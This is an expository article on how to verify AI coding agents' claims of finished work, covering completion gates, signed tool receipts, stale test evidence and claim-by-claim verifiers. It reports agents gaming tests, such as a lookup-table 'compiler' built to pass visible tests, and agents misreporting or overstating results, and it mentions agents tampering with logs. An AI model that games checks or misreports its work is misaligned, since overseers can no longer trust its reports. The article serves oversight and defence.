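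In the billing task, the condition "no test failed" would hold even if the agent deleted all the tests, so the condition should instead be "all 212 named tests ran and passed." That number should come from the actual project, because a gate that requires more tests than exist would reject good work.

A self-attested check has a different weakness. The rule is strict, but the agent being checked supplies the value. Suppose the billing agent fills in a form with the number of files it reviewed, and the gate requires that number to be exactly 40. The agent can write 40 however many files it reviewed. Requiring the field to be non-empty wouldn't help. The fix is for the gate to count the files in the harness's own record, which the agent can't write to.

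Bhardwaj and colleagues found three such checks in separate parts of their system. One required a passing verdict to include a written reason, but the engine tested whether the reason was blank by calling the reason's own function. A gate could supply an empty reason with that function altered to return "looks-fine", and the engine would accept it. The researchers fixed this by calling the programming language's standard function instead. Another check tested an installer that many systems would have refused to run, but it used a simulated system that accepted every installation. When the researchers rewrote the test to check where the installer put the package, five of its seven cases failed against the old installer.

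### When the tests pass and the work is wrong

"All tests must pass" can be partly self-attested too, because coding agents often write some of the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how this can go wrong even when the agent runs its tests every time. Four coding agents worked through three-step tasks in small web projects. Some runs included a one-page file of coding rules, some a neutral file of similar length, and some no file. Before the runs, Dhuri wrote tests from the task descriptions and kept them where the agents could not read them.

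Dhuri's software could read the tool calls of two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps, so a gate that required a test run before completion would have blocked none of them. But Codex reported the task complete in 11 of the 36 steps it carried out with the rules file, even though fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. In one of these steps, it reported that all 17 tests passed, but only one of the three hidden tests did.

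The cause was a conflict between two rules in the file. One required agents to implement exactly what the task specified, and the other required an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request, for any operation that a client might retry. Codex added this requirement to operations not mentioned in the task. Its own tests supplied the key, but the hidden tests did not, so most of the hidden tests failed. With the rules file, Codex scored 67.7% on average, compared with 99.0% when it had no file. The other agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

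The 11 steps come from only four projects, because later steps inherited the first mistake, and these 11 steps were the only such cases among 209 claims of completion. Codex's reading was defensible, as Dhuri acknowledges, because the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The mistake was therefore mainly a failure to settle the completion conditions in advance. A citation verifier would have confirmed the claim about the 17 tests. The agent had built its misunderstanding into both the program and the tests, so the tests could not expose it. A single test written from the task description by someone who had not seen the agent's code would have exposed the mistake.

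Tests from an independent author can also be too narrow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each came with a written specification and visible tests that covered its features one at a time. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, without adding requirements beyond the specification. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but it could not group the rows of a joined table.

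The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. A completion condition based on that score would also have selected the lookup table.

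Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a measure of "reward hacking", or exploiting a test instead of doing the task. That term implies more intent than their results support, because deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare and most of the failures they inspected came from features that worked separately but not together. The distinction matters little for a completion gate, since the database is unfinished either way, but it matters more for detecting cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that hidden tests helped very little in detecting cheating, while a model judge caught the clear cases well.

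Showing agents more tests does not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. More tests seem to help when the agent could do the missing work but had no signal that it was missing, and not when the work is too hard for it.

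The storage experiments support telling the agent its conditions, and SpecBench supports keeping some tests hidden. The billing company can do both if it tells the agent every requirement, including the rounding rule that all invoices must follow, but withholds a few test invoices, such as a refund with both a discount and tax. If a refusal quotes the hidden invoice that failed, the agent can write a fix for that invoice alone, and the company will need a new hidden test.

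## Recording evidence and keeping it current

To enforce a condition such as "all 212 tests ran and passed after the last edit", a gate needs a record of the test run and the code it tested. The harness writes such a record, called a receipt, for each tool call. It contains the call, its result and the state of the files at that moment.

### What a receipt contains

For the billing company's test run, a usable receipt might look like this:

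| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task and call | Billing fix, tool call 57 |
| Command | The full test command, with all its arguments |
| Exit code | 0 |
| Output | The full text, including the line "212 passed" |
| Time | Start time and duration |
| Code | Hash of the source files and settings files |
| Tests | Hash of the test files |

The exit code is the number a command returns when it ends, and zero normally means success. An exit code recorded without the full command can mislead. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for checking one agent's claims to another against signed records, and gives examples of test commands that return zero for the wrong reason. Adding "|| true" to a test command makes it return zero even if every test fails. Some test programs also return zero when an option selects no tests, because nothing failed.

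A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from data such as a file's contents. With a modern hash function, changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If the gate hashes the billing code and gets the value in the receipt, the code is the same as when the harness wrote the receipt. The match doesn't show that the test output in the receipt is real, because anyone who can write receipts could hash the real files and make up the output. Liu acknowledges this limit in the gate described earlier. Its hashes expose records that have changed or don't match, but malicious software supplying the records could invent a consistent set.

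In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the harness runs each tool and signs a receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened. The receipt also stores simple facts about the result, such as the number of emails a search returned. If the search returned three emails and the agent reports five, the report conflicts with the receipt.

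In Basu's published formula, the signature covers the receipt's ID, the tool name, the time and the hashes of the input and output, but not the number of results, even though Basu lists that number among the protected fields. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could change the three to a five without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole receipt would fix this. Basu's receipts also leave out the state of the files, so in the billing case they would show that the tests passed but not which version of the code was tested.

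### Who writes the record

An agent's own note that the tests passed is just another claim. Ghosh's protocol therefore separates results reported by the agent from results reported by an independent program that ran the call. A claim that rests only on the agent's reports stays "unproven", whatever those reports contain. The signing service classifies each result by the identity of the program that sent it, so an agent gains nothing by labeling its own result as independent. In Ghosh's tests, all 72 such claims were marked unproven. Half of them were true, so this rule denies honest agents credit for work that nobody else observed.

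The agent must also be unable to edit the record afterward. AI developers have caught agents tampering with records or with the software that monitors them, so telling the agent in the prompt not to edit the record is not enough. The harness should store receipts where the agent has no write access. Ghosh suggests running the signing service under a different user account, on a different machine or in a separately controlled system.

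These measures require the company to trust the harness instead of the agent. An attacker who takes over Ghosh's signing service can produce a valid record of anything. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign a receipt. A mail provider, for example, would sign one for each email. The company can then rely less on its own harness, but it needs every provider to cooperate. A test suite that runs on the company's own machines has no outside provider to sign for it.

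Even an accurate record of a real test run can mislead if the agent controls the folder in which the tests run. Python's pytest program, for instance, reads a settings file called conftest.py that can change the results. If Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, is set to ignore that file, its hash of the project stays the same whatever the file contains. Ghosh proposes copying the saved version into a fresh folder that the agent can't write to, running the tests there, and recording Git's hash of the copy. Ghosh has designed this method but not yet tested it.

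### How an old report can break correct code

Stale evidence can do damage long before an agent tries to finish, because agents use test results to decide what to change. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured this damage with 27 short Python functions. For each function, they saved a wrong version and a correct one. They then gave a model the correct version with feedback and asked for a revision, but allowed it to return the code unchanged. In one condition, the feedback was a fresh test report on that code. In another, it was a failure report from the wrong version, presented as if it described the current code.

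Every condition started from the same saved programs because, in an ordinary repair loop, feedback also affects which programs become correct. Comparing what happens to those programs afterward would mix that effect with the feedback's effect on programs that are already correct.

The researchers ran each condition five times per function, which gave 135 attempts. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, with about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

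| Feedback on a correct program | Programs the 7B model broke | Programs the 14B model broke |
|---|---|---|
| Current result, pass or fail only | 0 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Current detailed report | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| No test result | 0 of 135 | 10 of 135 |
| Neutral text of matched length | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |
| Outdated failure report | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |

With the 14B model, the outdated report led to 34 broken programs and the current one to 4. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 37. The 7B model's results point the same way but are not statistically significant. All five of its failures with the current report came from replies that said only that it was done, with no code.

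The neutral text was a control with no information about the task, yet the 14B model still broke 17 programs when given it. Some of the damage therefore came from asking for a revision alongside a long, useless message. The model changed the code in 78% of attempts with the neutral text and 82% with the outdated report, but only 47% with the current report. The current report probably helped by giving the model a reason to leave the code alone. The 13-point gap between the outdated report and the neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

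One function shows how the content of an outdated report can cause harm. It encrypts text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The correct shift was 4, but the old version used 12, so it would turn "a" into "m" instead of "e". A report of that failure would be accurate for the old version but not for the correct one. When the 7B model received the old report with the correct program, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The 14B model didn't make this mistake, but it broke other functions, and its 34 failures were spread over 12 of the 27 tasks.

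These small models worked on public exercises that may have been in their training data. A stronger model might detect that the report doesn't fit the code, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best agents. Gao and colleagues' remedy, which doesn't depend on the model, is to attach a hash of the code, a hash of the tests and a run ID to each report. If the code hash doesn't match the current code, the harness must not let the report trigger a change, but it can rerun the tests to get a current report. In a separate trial, a set of guards that included this rule kept the model from breaking any correct programs, but the model also repaired slightly fewer incorrect ones.

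### When a passing result expires

The billing agent has the opposite problem, because its outdated result is a pass. Such a result can get past a careful checker, as Ghosh's experiment shows. The experiment tested the protocol on 712 false messages, including forged signatures, invented events and records taken from other runs. The protocol accepted only ten, all of which cited genuine but stale evidence. In five of them, the sender cited a test suite's earlier pass, although the code had since changed and the suite had then failed. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and the sender cited the first write.

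The signatures couldn't reveal the problem, because every cited event had happened. The gate should hash the current code and test files and compare the hashes with those in the receipt to check whether the billing agent's passing test result still applies. The last edit would change the code hash, so the harness would have to rerun the tests.

Ghosh also suggests rejecting evidence above a certain age, or evidence from before the last known change. An age limit is easy to add but crude, because an agent can break a program a few seconds after the tests pass, while a day-old result is still good if nothing has changed. Comparing hashes directly tests whether the files are the same.

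The comparison has to cover everything that could affect the result, which may include more than the agent's own changes. In the episode from Pang and colleagues mentioned earlier, a new commit invalidated an approval, and two minutes later the workflow opened a replacement request to merge the code. Almost an hour later, a reviewing agent found that the required checks still referred to an earlier state of the merge, so it stopped instead of relying on the old passing results. This is a single episode, but it shows why a receipt for a merge should identify both the new code and the code it will join.

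A matching hash also doesn't rule out a later run in which the same tests failed on the same code. This can happen when a test depends on timing or on an outside service. In Ghosh's protocol, the sender chooses which records to show, so it can leave out the later failure. Ghosh proposes requiring the sender to include every record from the cited test run onward. Each record would contain the hash of the one before, so a gap would be visible. A stop gate inside the harness can catch the later failure more easily because it can read the whole log and use the latest run.

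The files can also change between the check and the end of the run. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in their system. A gate can narrow the gap by stopping the agent's background programs before the final test run and hashing the files again before accepting the work.

The last edit affects only some of the claims in the billing report. If the agent read a file and later edited it, the claim that it read the file is still true, but its finding that the file did not contain the bug may now be out of date.

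### Records of actions and checks of the final state

As the house-fund task showed, some claims need evidence from the record of what the agent did, and others need an inspection of the final state. "I read all 40 files" needs the record, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged. A claim about order, such as "I asked for approval before deleting the old invoices", also needs the record, because the invoices are gone at the end whether or not the agent asked first.

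By contrast, checking the claim "I changed only one source file" requires inspecting the files. The record may show a single edit, but a script that the agent ran could have changed other files. The harness can check by comparing hashes of every source file from before and after the run. Checking "The new version is running" also requires inspecting the final state. Before accepting a test release, Pang and colleagues' workflow confirmed which version was running. In the release they describe most fully, it also found that the service had not restarted and was answering requests, that the recent logs contained no serious errors, and that two tests of the whole system passed.

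The claim about the 212 tests needs both the record, which shows that the tests ran and passed, and the current hashes, which show whether the result still applies. For example, an agent could weaken a test, run the suite, and then restore the original test. The final files would look untouched, but the record would show that the test files had a different hash during the run.

Claims that something did not happen are harder to verify. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, an investigator who believes the agent skipped a required action can name the tool the agent should have called. The verifier uses that name only to decide where to look, not as evidence that the call is missing. The log may also be incomplete, as in the earlier case of the email that only the mail gateway recorded.

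The review tool by Kim and colleagues uses hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set points such as before and after a tool call. Because hooks can miss some calls, the tool also keeps an unaltered copy of the session transcript and treats that copy as the authoritative record. When it finds missing or unfamiliar entries, it marks them instead of silently dropping them.

### When the recorder fails

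A recorder that misses a test run can block an agent whose work is finished. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) reports this problem in a study of an AI-assisted software development method with eight phases and a gate after each. To leave the testing phase, the agent needs a passing result from the recorder, a separate program that watches test runs, and it has no tool for entering that result itself.

In 4 of 12 projects, the recorder failed to register a test run that had passed. All four agents worked around this by giving the recorder the output of a real run, and they disclosed it without being asked. None of them falsified a result, but the recorder didn't track where its input came from, so it couldn't have stopped them from doing so.

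The recorder was designed to detect a pass from the wording of the test output. One test program put the words in an order that the recorder couldn't match, and in another case a command option suppressed the summary. Reading the exit code would have avoided both problems. In a third case, the wording was right but the recorder never started, and Moreira could not determine why.

The gate could also keep using an old failure if the recorder couldn't read the later successful run, however many times the agent reran the tests. An earlier defect had a similar effect because the server that enforced the gate loaded the project's state only when it started, so it could miss a pass recorded after that. Moreira fixed this by making the server reload the state before each tool call.

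In all four cases, the project's completion record correctly listed the tests as passed but omitted the recorder's failure. Someone who read only those records would have concluded that the gate had worked in all 12 projects. Moreira designed the method, ran the projects and judged the results, and 12 projects that all used one model can't establish how often recorders fail elsewhere. Even so, using the same status for "not observed" and "observed and failed" was a clear design flaw, because the first requires checking the recorder and the second requires checking the code.

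The opposite mistake is to treat a missing result as a pass. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) warns that GitHub, the code-hosting service, accepts a required check with the status "skipped" or "neutral". A team that uses GitHub to block unverified work must therefore make its evidence check report a failure when the evidence is missing, though the accompanying message can still explain that the evidence was missing.

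Ghosh's protocol made a related mistake with two honest claims. An agent had received a "page not found" response from a website, which shows that the site was reachable. The recorder kept only whether each request had succeeded and classed this response as a failure, so the verifier rejected the claim that the agent had reached the site. If the recorder had kept the status code, the verifier could have interpreted it correctly.

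The harness should also keep the exit code and full output of the billing tests, and the gate should report "no readable test result for this version" separately from "3 of 212 tests failed". The agent can't finish in either case, but only failed tests are a reason to change the code.

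## Matching statements to commands and files

Once the harness keeps receipts, a citation verifier can check the agent's report against them in five steps. It splits the report into single claims, classifies each claim, selects evidence that could confirm or refute it, compares the claim with that evidence, and returns a verdict with a pointer to the evidence. The comparison is often simple, but selecting the evidence is harder because false claims often appear alongside real commands and edits that prove only a narrower claim.

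### Splitting the report

"Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now" contains two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The verifier has to keep every qualification with its claim, since "the tests pass on Linux" is weaker than "the tests pass". It can merge repeated statements only when they concern the same version of the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) followed this merging rule in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which studied reports from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions that Transluce also used.

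Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the agent's records. They counted any unsupported claim, however minor, whereas Transluce found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions from the same collection. The reports averaged nearly six claims that the annotators could settle, so a reader couldn't tell from a single verdict on a whole report which claim to distrust.

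The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Users probably notice a broken fix more readily than a wrong count, so overstatements may make up a smaller share of faulty claims in general. Even so, a verifier that only checks whether commands ran would miss many faulty claims.

### Choosing the evidence

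Each kind of claim needs different evidence:

| Kind of claim | Evidence that can settle it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Tool results containing the file's text | Counting a filename in a folder listing |
| Ran a command | The call, its arguments, its exit code and its full output | Treating a filtered summary as a clean result |
| Changed something | The file or system before and after | Crediting an edit to the wrong component or version |
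| Found a value | The stored value, or a fresh count | Accepting a number because the agent did look |
| Achieved a result | A check of that result, under the claimed conditions, on the final version | Relying on a narrower test |
| Found nothing else | Evidence covering every item in the set | Treating an empty search as proof |

OverclaimBench requires that at least one line unique to the file reached the agent, which is a reasonable minimum for claims about reading. The claim "I read the whole file" is supported only if every line reached the agent.

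A claim about running a command has to match the command's arguments and output as well as its name. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker called Biome but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The line showed that the check had run, but Biome can print the same line when it has found errors.

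Agents often make a real edit but misreport where it is. One agent edited a list on a settings page and reported the change as if it had edited the separate card that the user had asked about. Another reported that a fix was "already on that PR" (pull request, a request to merge code), but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. A verifier therefore has to check that the edit is in the component and version the agent claimed.

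A tool call to save data may report success yet leave the data unchanged. For a claim that an action changed stored data, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* requires both the tool call and the final state as evidence. The paper tested verifiers on recorded runs with planted failures of this kind, and scored each by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate on matching clean runs. Its own verifier scored a perfect 1.00. Two others that received the full transcript scored -0.10 and -0.20, which means they flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones.

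Numbers are easier to check, because ordinary code can recount them. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 after it added four, but the folder contained ten. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* lets code settle a claim only if the claim states exactly what the code tested. "The command exited with zero" can pass this way, but "the command exited with zero, so the change is safe" needs a further check.

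Claims of success are the most likely to rest on evidence that is real but too narrow. One agent rebuilt a software plugin and tested its startup with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried to start it. Another agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. Testing the page itself would have revealed the problem.

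Whether a claim of absence is supported depends on how much the agent examined. Basu's rule requires the cited tool call to have returned nothing. That is enough for "no emails matched your search" but too weak for "no other file has the bug", because a search for one faulty expression can miss the same bug in another form. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* is stricter and does not accept an empty search or a shortened view of a file as proof that something is absent from unexamined content. For requirements containing words such as "all" or "none", a separate model call checks whether the evidence covers the whole set. By default, this call runs only when the verifier is handling eight or more requirements together, so a single claim about all 40 billing files might not be checked this way.

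### Deciding in advance what would count

If a model selects the evidence after seeing the results, it may accept whatever is available. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which checks scientific papers written by agents, has a reviewing agent write a plan for each claim that it can test by running code. The plan states the expected observations and when to stop. If the first run is inconclusive, the agent can revise the plan.

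*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) fixes the acceptable combinations of evidence for each conclusion before any check runs. In its example, a company accepts a security report for investigation if the report has a description and either a severity rating with a reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. A separate program records the results and blocks any conclusion that lacks a complete combination. On 480 tasks built from public records, an agent that could see the requirements but had no such program reached unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time, compared with 0% with the program.

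The zero follows from the design, since the program blocks every conclusion that its rules don't permit. Khosravi and Huo write that "Authorization is not truth," because a wrong rule or check result can still produce a false conclusion. The scores for justified conclusions are more informative because they measure how useful the agent is. With refusals alone, one model averaged 30.1 points out of 100, partly because it gave up while another combination could still have succeeded. Telling it which checks remained raised the average to 45.5, and running those checks automatically raised it to 59.2, the maximum possible on those tasks. A verifier should therefore name the missing evidence when it withholds approval.

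Verifiers can also require too much evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra and their categories of error to check each claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model with a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. One of the detector's false alarms was about an agent's claim that installing some packages had created a lock file, which lists their exact versions. The file had been absent before the installation, the installation had succeeded, and such an installation normally creates one, but the detector flagged the claim because nobody had looked at the file afterward. If the files are still available, a verifier can check them before rejecting a claim like this.

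### The billing report, claim by claim

We can now apply the same steps to the billing agent's four claims about its own work. Suppose the file with the rounding bug is one of the 31 the agent opened.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Truthful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read all 40 files" | Tool results contain text from 31 files | Contradicted | "I opened 31 of the 40 files. I did not open these nine", with their names |
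| "All 212 tests pass" | Call 57 shows 212 passes, but on an earlier version | Unresolved | "All 212 tests passed before my last edit. I have not run them since." |
| "No other file has the bug" | The agent opened 30 of the 39 other files | Unresolved | "I found no sign of the bug in the 30 other files I opened. I have not checked the remaining nine." |
| "The rounding error is fixed" | The agent edited the rounding code, and no test has run on the final version | Unresolved | "I changed the rounding code but have not tested the final version." |

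No single tool call shows that the agent left nine files unopened. The pointer for the first verdict should therefore list all 40 files, with the relevant tool call beside each of the 31 the agent opened and a blank beside each of the other nine. A reviewer can then check the blanks against the log.

The pointer for the second claim is the receipt for call 57 and the two code hashes that don't match. Rerunning the tests would settle this claim. The fourth claim also needs the reproduction test from the completion conditions, since the 212 tests may never have detected the rounding error.

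"No other file has the bug" is a claim about each of the other 39 files. Finding the bug in any of them would contradict the statement, but supporting it requires evidence about all 39, and the agent never opened nine of them. If the agent searched all 40 files for the exact faulty expression and found no other matches, that would support the claim that the expression appears nowhere else, but it wouldn't rule out a rounding bug written differently.

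The truthful version of this claim also needs support. The log shows that the agent received the text of the 30 files, but not that it looked for the bug in each one. A reviewer could test the file-by-file findings that the completion conditions require.

A rewrite should keep what the agent did achieve. Yang and colleagues warn that if a scoring system rewards only the absence of false claims, an agent can do well by reporting almost nothing. They suggest testing the system on an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same work. The accurate report should score highest. For the billing agent, "I may not have checked everything" would be harder to fault than the original report, but much less useful than the names of the nine files.

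### LEDGER: a graph for human reviewers

A person checking such verdicts needs to find the evidence for each claim quickly. LEDGER, a review tool that Kim and colleagues released in August 2026, shows the links between claims and evidence as a graph. Its lowest layer contains the recorded messages, tool calls and results. The layer above groups these into small units of work, such as a command with its output, and shows files, patches, tables and plots as separate items. The top layer groups the units into phases, such as inspecting the data, making a change or validating a result.

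Labeled arrows connect these items. An action "uses" one file and "produces" another, a change is "checked_by" a test, and a finding "supports" a claim. The reviewer can follow the arrows back from a claim and open the original records. In the billing case, an accurate graph would have no "checked_by" arrow from the last edit to a test run, so the reviewer could easily see that the edit was untested.

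Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two Codex sessions. In one, the agent summarized hourly air-quality measurements. The graph linked the daily pattern it reported to the plot and tables, and those to the script, including a first attempt that failed because an optional package was missing. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. It wrote and tested the function, noticed that it hadn't handled missing nodes, then added a guard and ran a second test. The agent's final report mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed two and which behavior each had checked.

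Ordinary code parses the transcript to produce the graph's lowest layer. A language model builds the rest by deciding which records belong together and which arrows to draw, and it can make mistakes. A missing "checked_by" arrow might mean that no test ran, or that the model missed a test that did. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the graph as an aid to review and keep the original records one click away. Two demonstrations don't show how often the arrows are right, or whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than without it.

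### Agent-as-a-Verifier: from claims to verdicts

*Agent-as-a-Verifier*, a November 2026 system from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, divides the work among six roles, each a separate language model call with no shared conversation. None of the roles can award a passing verdict. Ordinary code coordinates them and computes the verdicts by applying fixed rules to their results.

An extractor first turns the task, the transcript and the final answer into a graph of claims, with an arrow from each premise to the claim that relies on it. Code adds an entry for each recorded tool call, with a hash of its result. Both steps happen before any check runs, so the extractor can't reword a claim to suit the evidence.

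A second role writes the conditions that would together establish each claim. For the steps in the agent's argument, it may consult the transcript and the delivered files. For the final outcome, it sees only the task and a description of the starting state, not the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce "fix the bug" to "the provided tests pass". Each condition is either mandatory or advisory and specifies whether the transcript is enough to check it or someone must examine the delivered work.

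A critic then checks whether the conditions are too weak or too strict. If a claim c has conditions φ₁ to φₙ, the critic looks for a possible situation in which every φ is true but c is false, which would show that the conditions are too weak. It also looks for a situation in which c is true but some φ is false, which would show that they are too strict. For the claim "the rounding error is fixed", the condition "all 212 tests pass" is too weak if no test covers the customer's invoice. Requiring the fix to use a particular library function would be too strict if another method gave correct totals. In the experiments, the critic had up to four rounds, and the claim stayed unverified if an objection remained after the last one.

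The remaining three roles handle the checks. One proposes a procedure for each condition, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the run followed the procedure and whether the result settles the condition. The reviewer can order up to three reruns. Code then computes a verdict for each claim:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory condition fails |
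| Verified | Every condition holds |
| Partial | Some conditions hold, and the system has no way to check the others |
| Unverified | Anything else, such as a check that crashed |

A final outcome that meets every condition, but partly on limited evidence, gets a fifth verdict, "supported", which ranks just below "verified".

Claims also depend on their premises. Suppose the billing agent argues that only one file rounds invoice totals, that it has corrected that file, and that all invoice totals are therefore right. If nobody has verified the first premise, the conclusion is unverified too, however well the agent corrected the file. With the verdicts in the order refuted, unverified, partial, verified, the rule is

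v(c) = min(local verdict on c, verdicts on the premises of c).

The final outcome is exempt because its conditions come from the task and don't rely on the agent's argument. The billing agent might wrongly blame the error on currency conversion and still have corrected the invoice. Refuting the explanation removes a reason to believe the fix works, but testing the invoice directly can show that it does.

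This exemption makes sense for judging the work, but the false explanation would still be in the report. A company that wants an accurate report should show the verdict on every claim, including the intermediate ones. The minimum rule is also too harsh in marking a claim as refuted whenever one of its premises is refuted, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A citation verifier should treat such a claim as unresolved unless evidence contradicts the claim itself.

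### How well it chose between runs

The researchers tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They gave the system five recorded runs of each task and asked it to pick the best one. All five runs had passed the benchmark's tests in 50 tasks and failed them in three, so the choice made no difference in those tasks. The other 36 tasks had a mixture of passes and failures.

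*Agent-as-a-Verifier* chose correctly in 30 of those 36 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier, an earlier system that scores transcripts without running checks, chose correctly in 24 with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. The earlier system had trouble telling the runs apart and scored 139 of the 180 between 0.45 and 0.55.

The lead is smaller against that system's best published result, which is about 28 of the 36 tasks and used a different model. The scoring may also favor the newer system, because the researchers gave credit if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, and a system with few possible verdicts is more likely to produce ties.

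The six misses had three causes, each affecting two tasks. In two tasks, the system marked a failed run as verified because it compared the agent's work with data the agent had produced. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read the task too literally. One of those runs had imported a standard Python module that wasn't on the task's list of permitted libraries. In the last two, the decisive check couldn't run in the test environment.

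The benchmark's tests can also pass incorrect programs. One task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v, which satisfy Av = λv. For a two-by-two matrix with top row (a, b), the agent's program computed v as (b, λ − a). This formula is valid in exact arithmetic when b isn't zero. But when a is huge, the computer can round λ and a to the same number, which makes the second entry zero and the answer wrong. The system found such a matrix after trying 4,083 inputs. The benchmark had passed the program because its correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size.

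Even with the fixed rules, language models still extract the claims, interpret the task, choose the checks and review the evidence. In the main experiment, the same model, Luna, filled all six roles, so they could share its blind spots. The researchers replaced Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra on selected tasks where they had already found errors. In one task, the agent had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. Luna verified a wrong answer by checking it against the agent's own ranking. Terra avoided this error by claiming only that the answer matched the recorded ranking, and returned "partial".

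On a correct run of the same task, Luna refuted the claim that the agent had used the required software version, because no output had printed the version number. As with the false alarm about the lock file, the check required one form of proof when another was available. Terra accepted the recorded use of the installed package as evidence, but it repeated some of Luna's other errors, including an overly literal reading of which libraries were permitted.

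The system is also slow. Checking one run took tens of minutes, while the run itself had taken about three. That may be worthwhile for a security fix, but hardly for a small edit that a developer can read in a minute.

### Explanations and judgments

Some claims have no command or file that matches them directly. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an audio player produced no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be passing on the sound, and the final report stated this as the established cause. The agent then built a replacement successfully, but this showed only that the new code compiled. Testing such an explanation means separating the proposed cause from the alternatives, for example by changing only that component and listening for sound. Until someone does that, the report should say only that the component may be the cause.

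An agent's reasons for its own actions are even harder to verify. If the billing agent writes, "I skipped nine files because they contain only test data", the verifier can check what the files contain, but not whether that was why the agent skipped them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* compares the tool calls an agent reports with logs the agent can't edit, but treats stated intentions and inferences as the agent's own account.

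Basu's verifier labels inferences instead of passing or rejecting them. If an agent writes that "Alice seems stressed about the project", the verifier confirms that the agent retrieved emails from Alice and marks the statement as an inference. The label stops a guess from looking like a recorded fact, but the existence of the emails is little evidence of Alice's mood. On Basu's artificial test cases, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. The second figure depends partly on the model labeling its own statements honestly.

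Khosravi and Huo's system accepts judgments such as "this change is low risk" only as attestations, which record that an identified person or model made the judgment. The billing company could adopt the same rule. A verifier could then confirm that a named engineer had reviewed the final version and called it low risk, but the engineer could still be wrong.

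## Checking cited sources

The billing agent's fifth claim, that the library's documentation requires its rounding mode, depends on a page that the company doesn't control. The receipts can show whether the agent opened the page, but not whether the page supports the claim. A verifier has to answer three questions about a cited source, and taking them from easiest to hardest saves work. Does the source exist, with the author, title and date that the report gives? Does it contain the quoted words or figure? Does the passage support the claim as worded?

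Ordinary code can answer most of the first two questions, while the third needs a person or a model judge. Passing one check is weak evidence that a citation will pass the next. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, points out that a database lookup can often expose an invented court case but can fail to flag a real case that doesn't support the argument.

### Dead links and invented links

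To check a link, a program requests the page and reads the server's status code. A code of 200 means that the server sent a page, and 404 means that it found none at that address. A 404 doesn't show that the agent invented the link, because real pages move or disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separated the two cases in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* by using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive held a copy from any date. If it held none, they classed the link as hallucinated, meaning that the page probably never existed.

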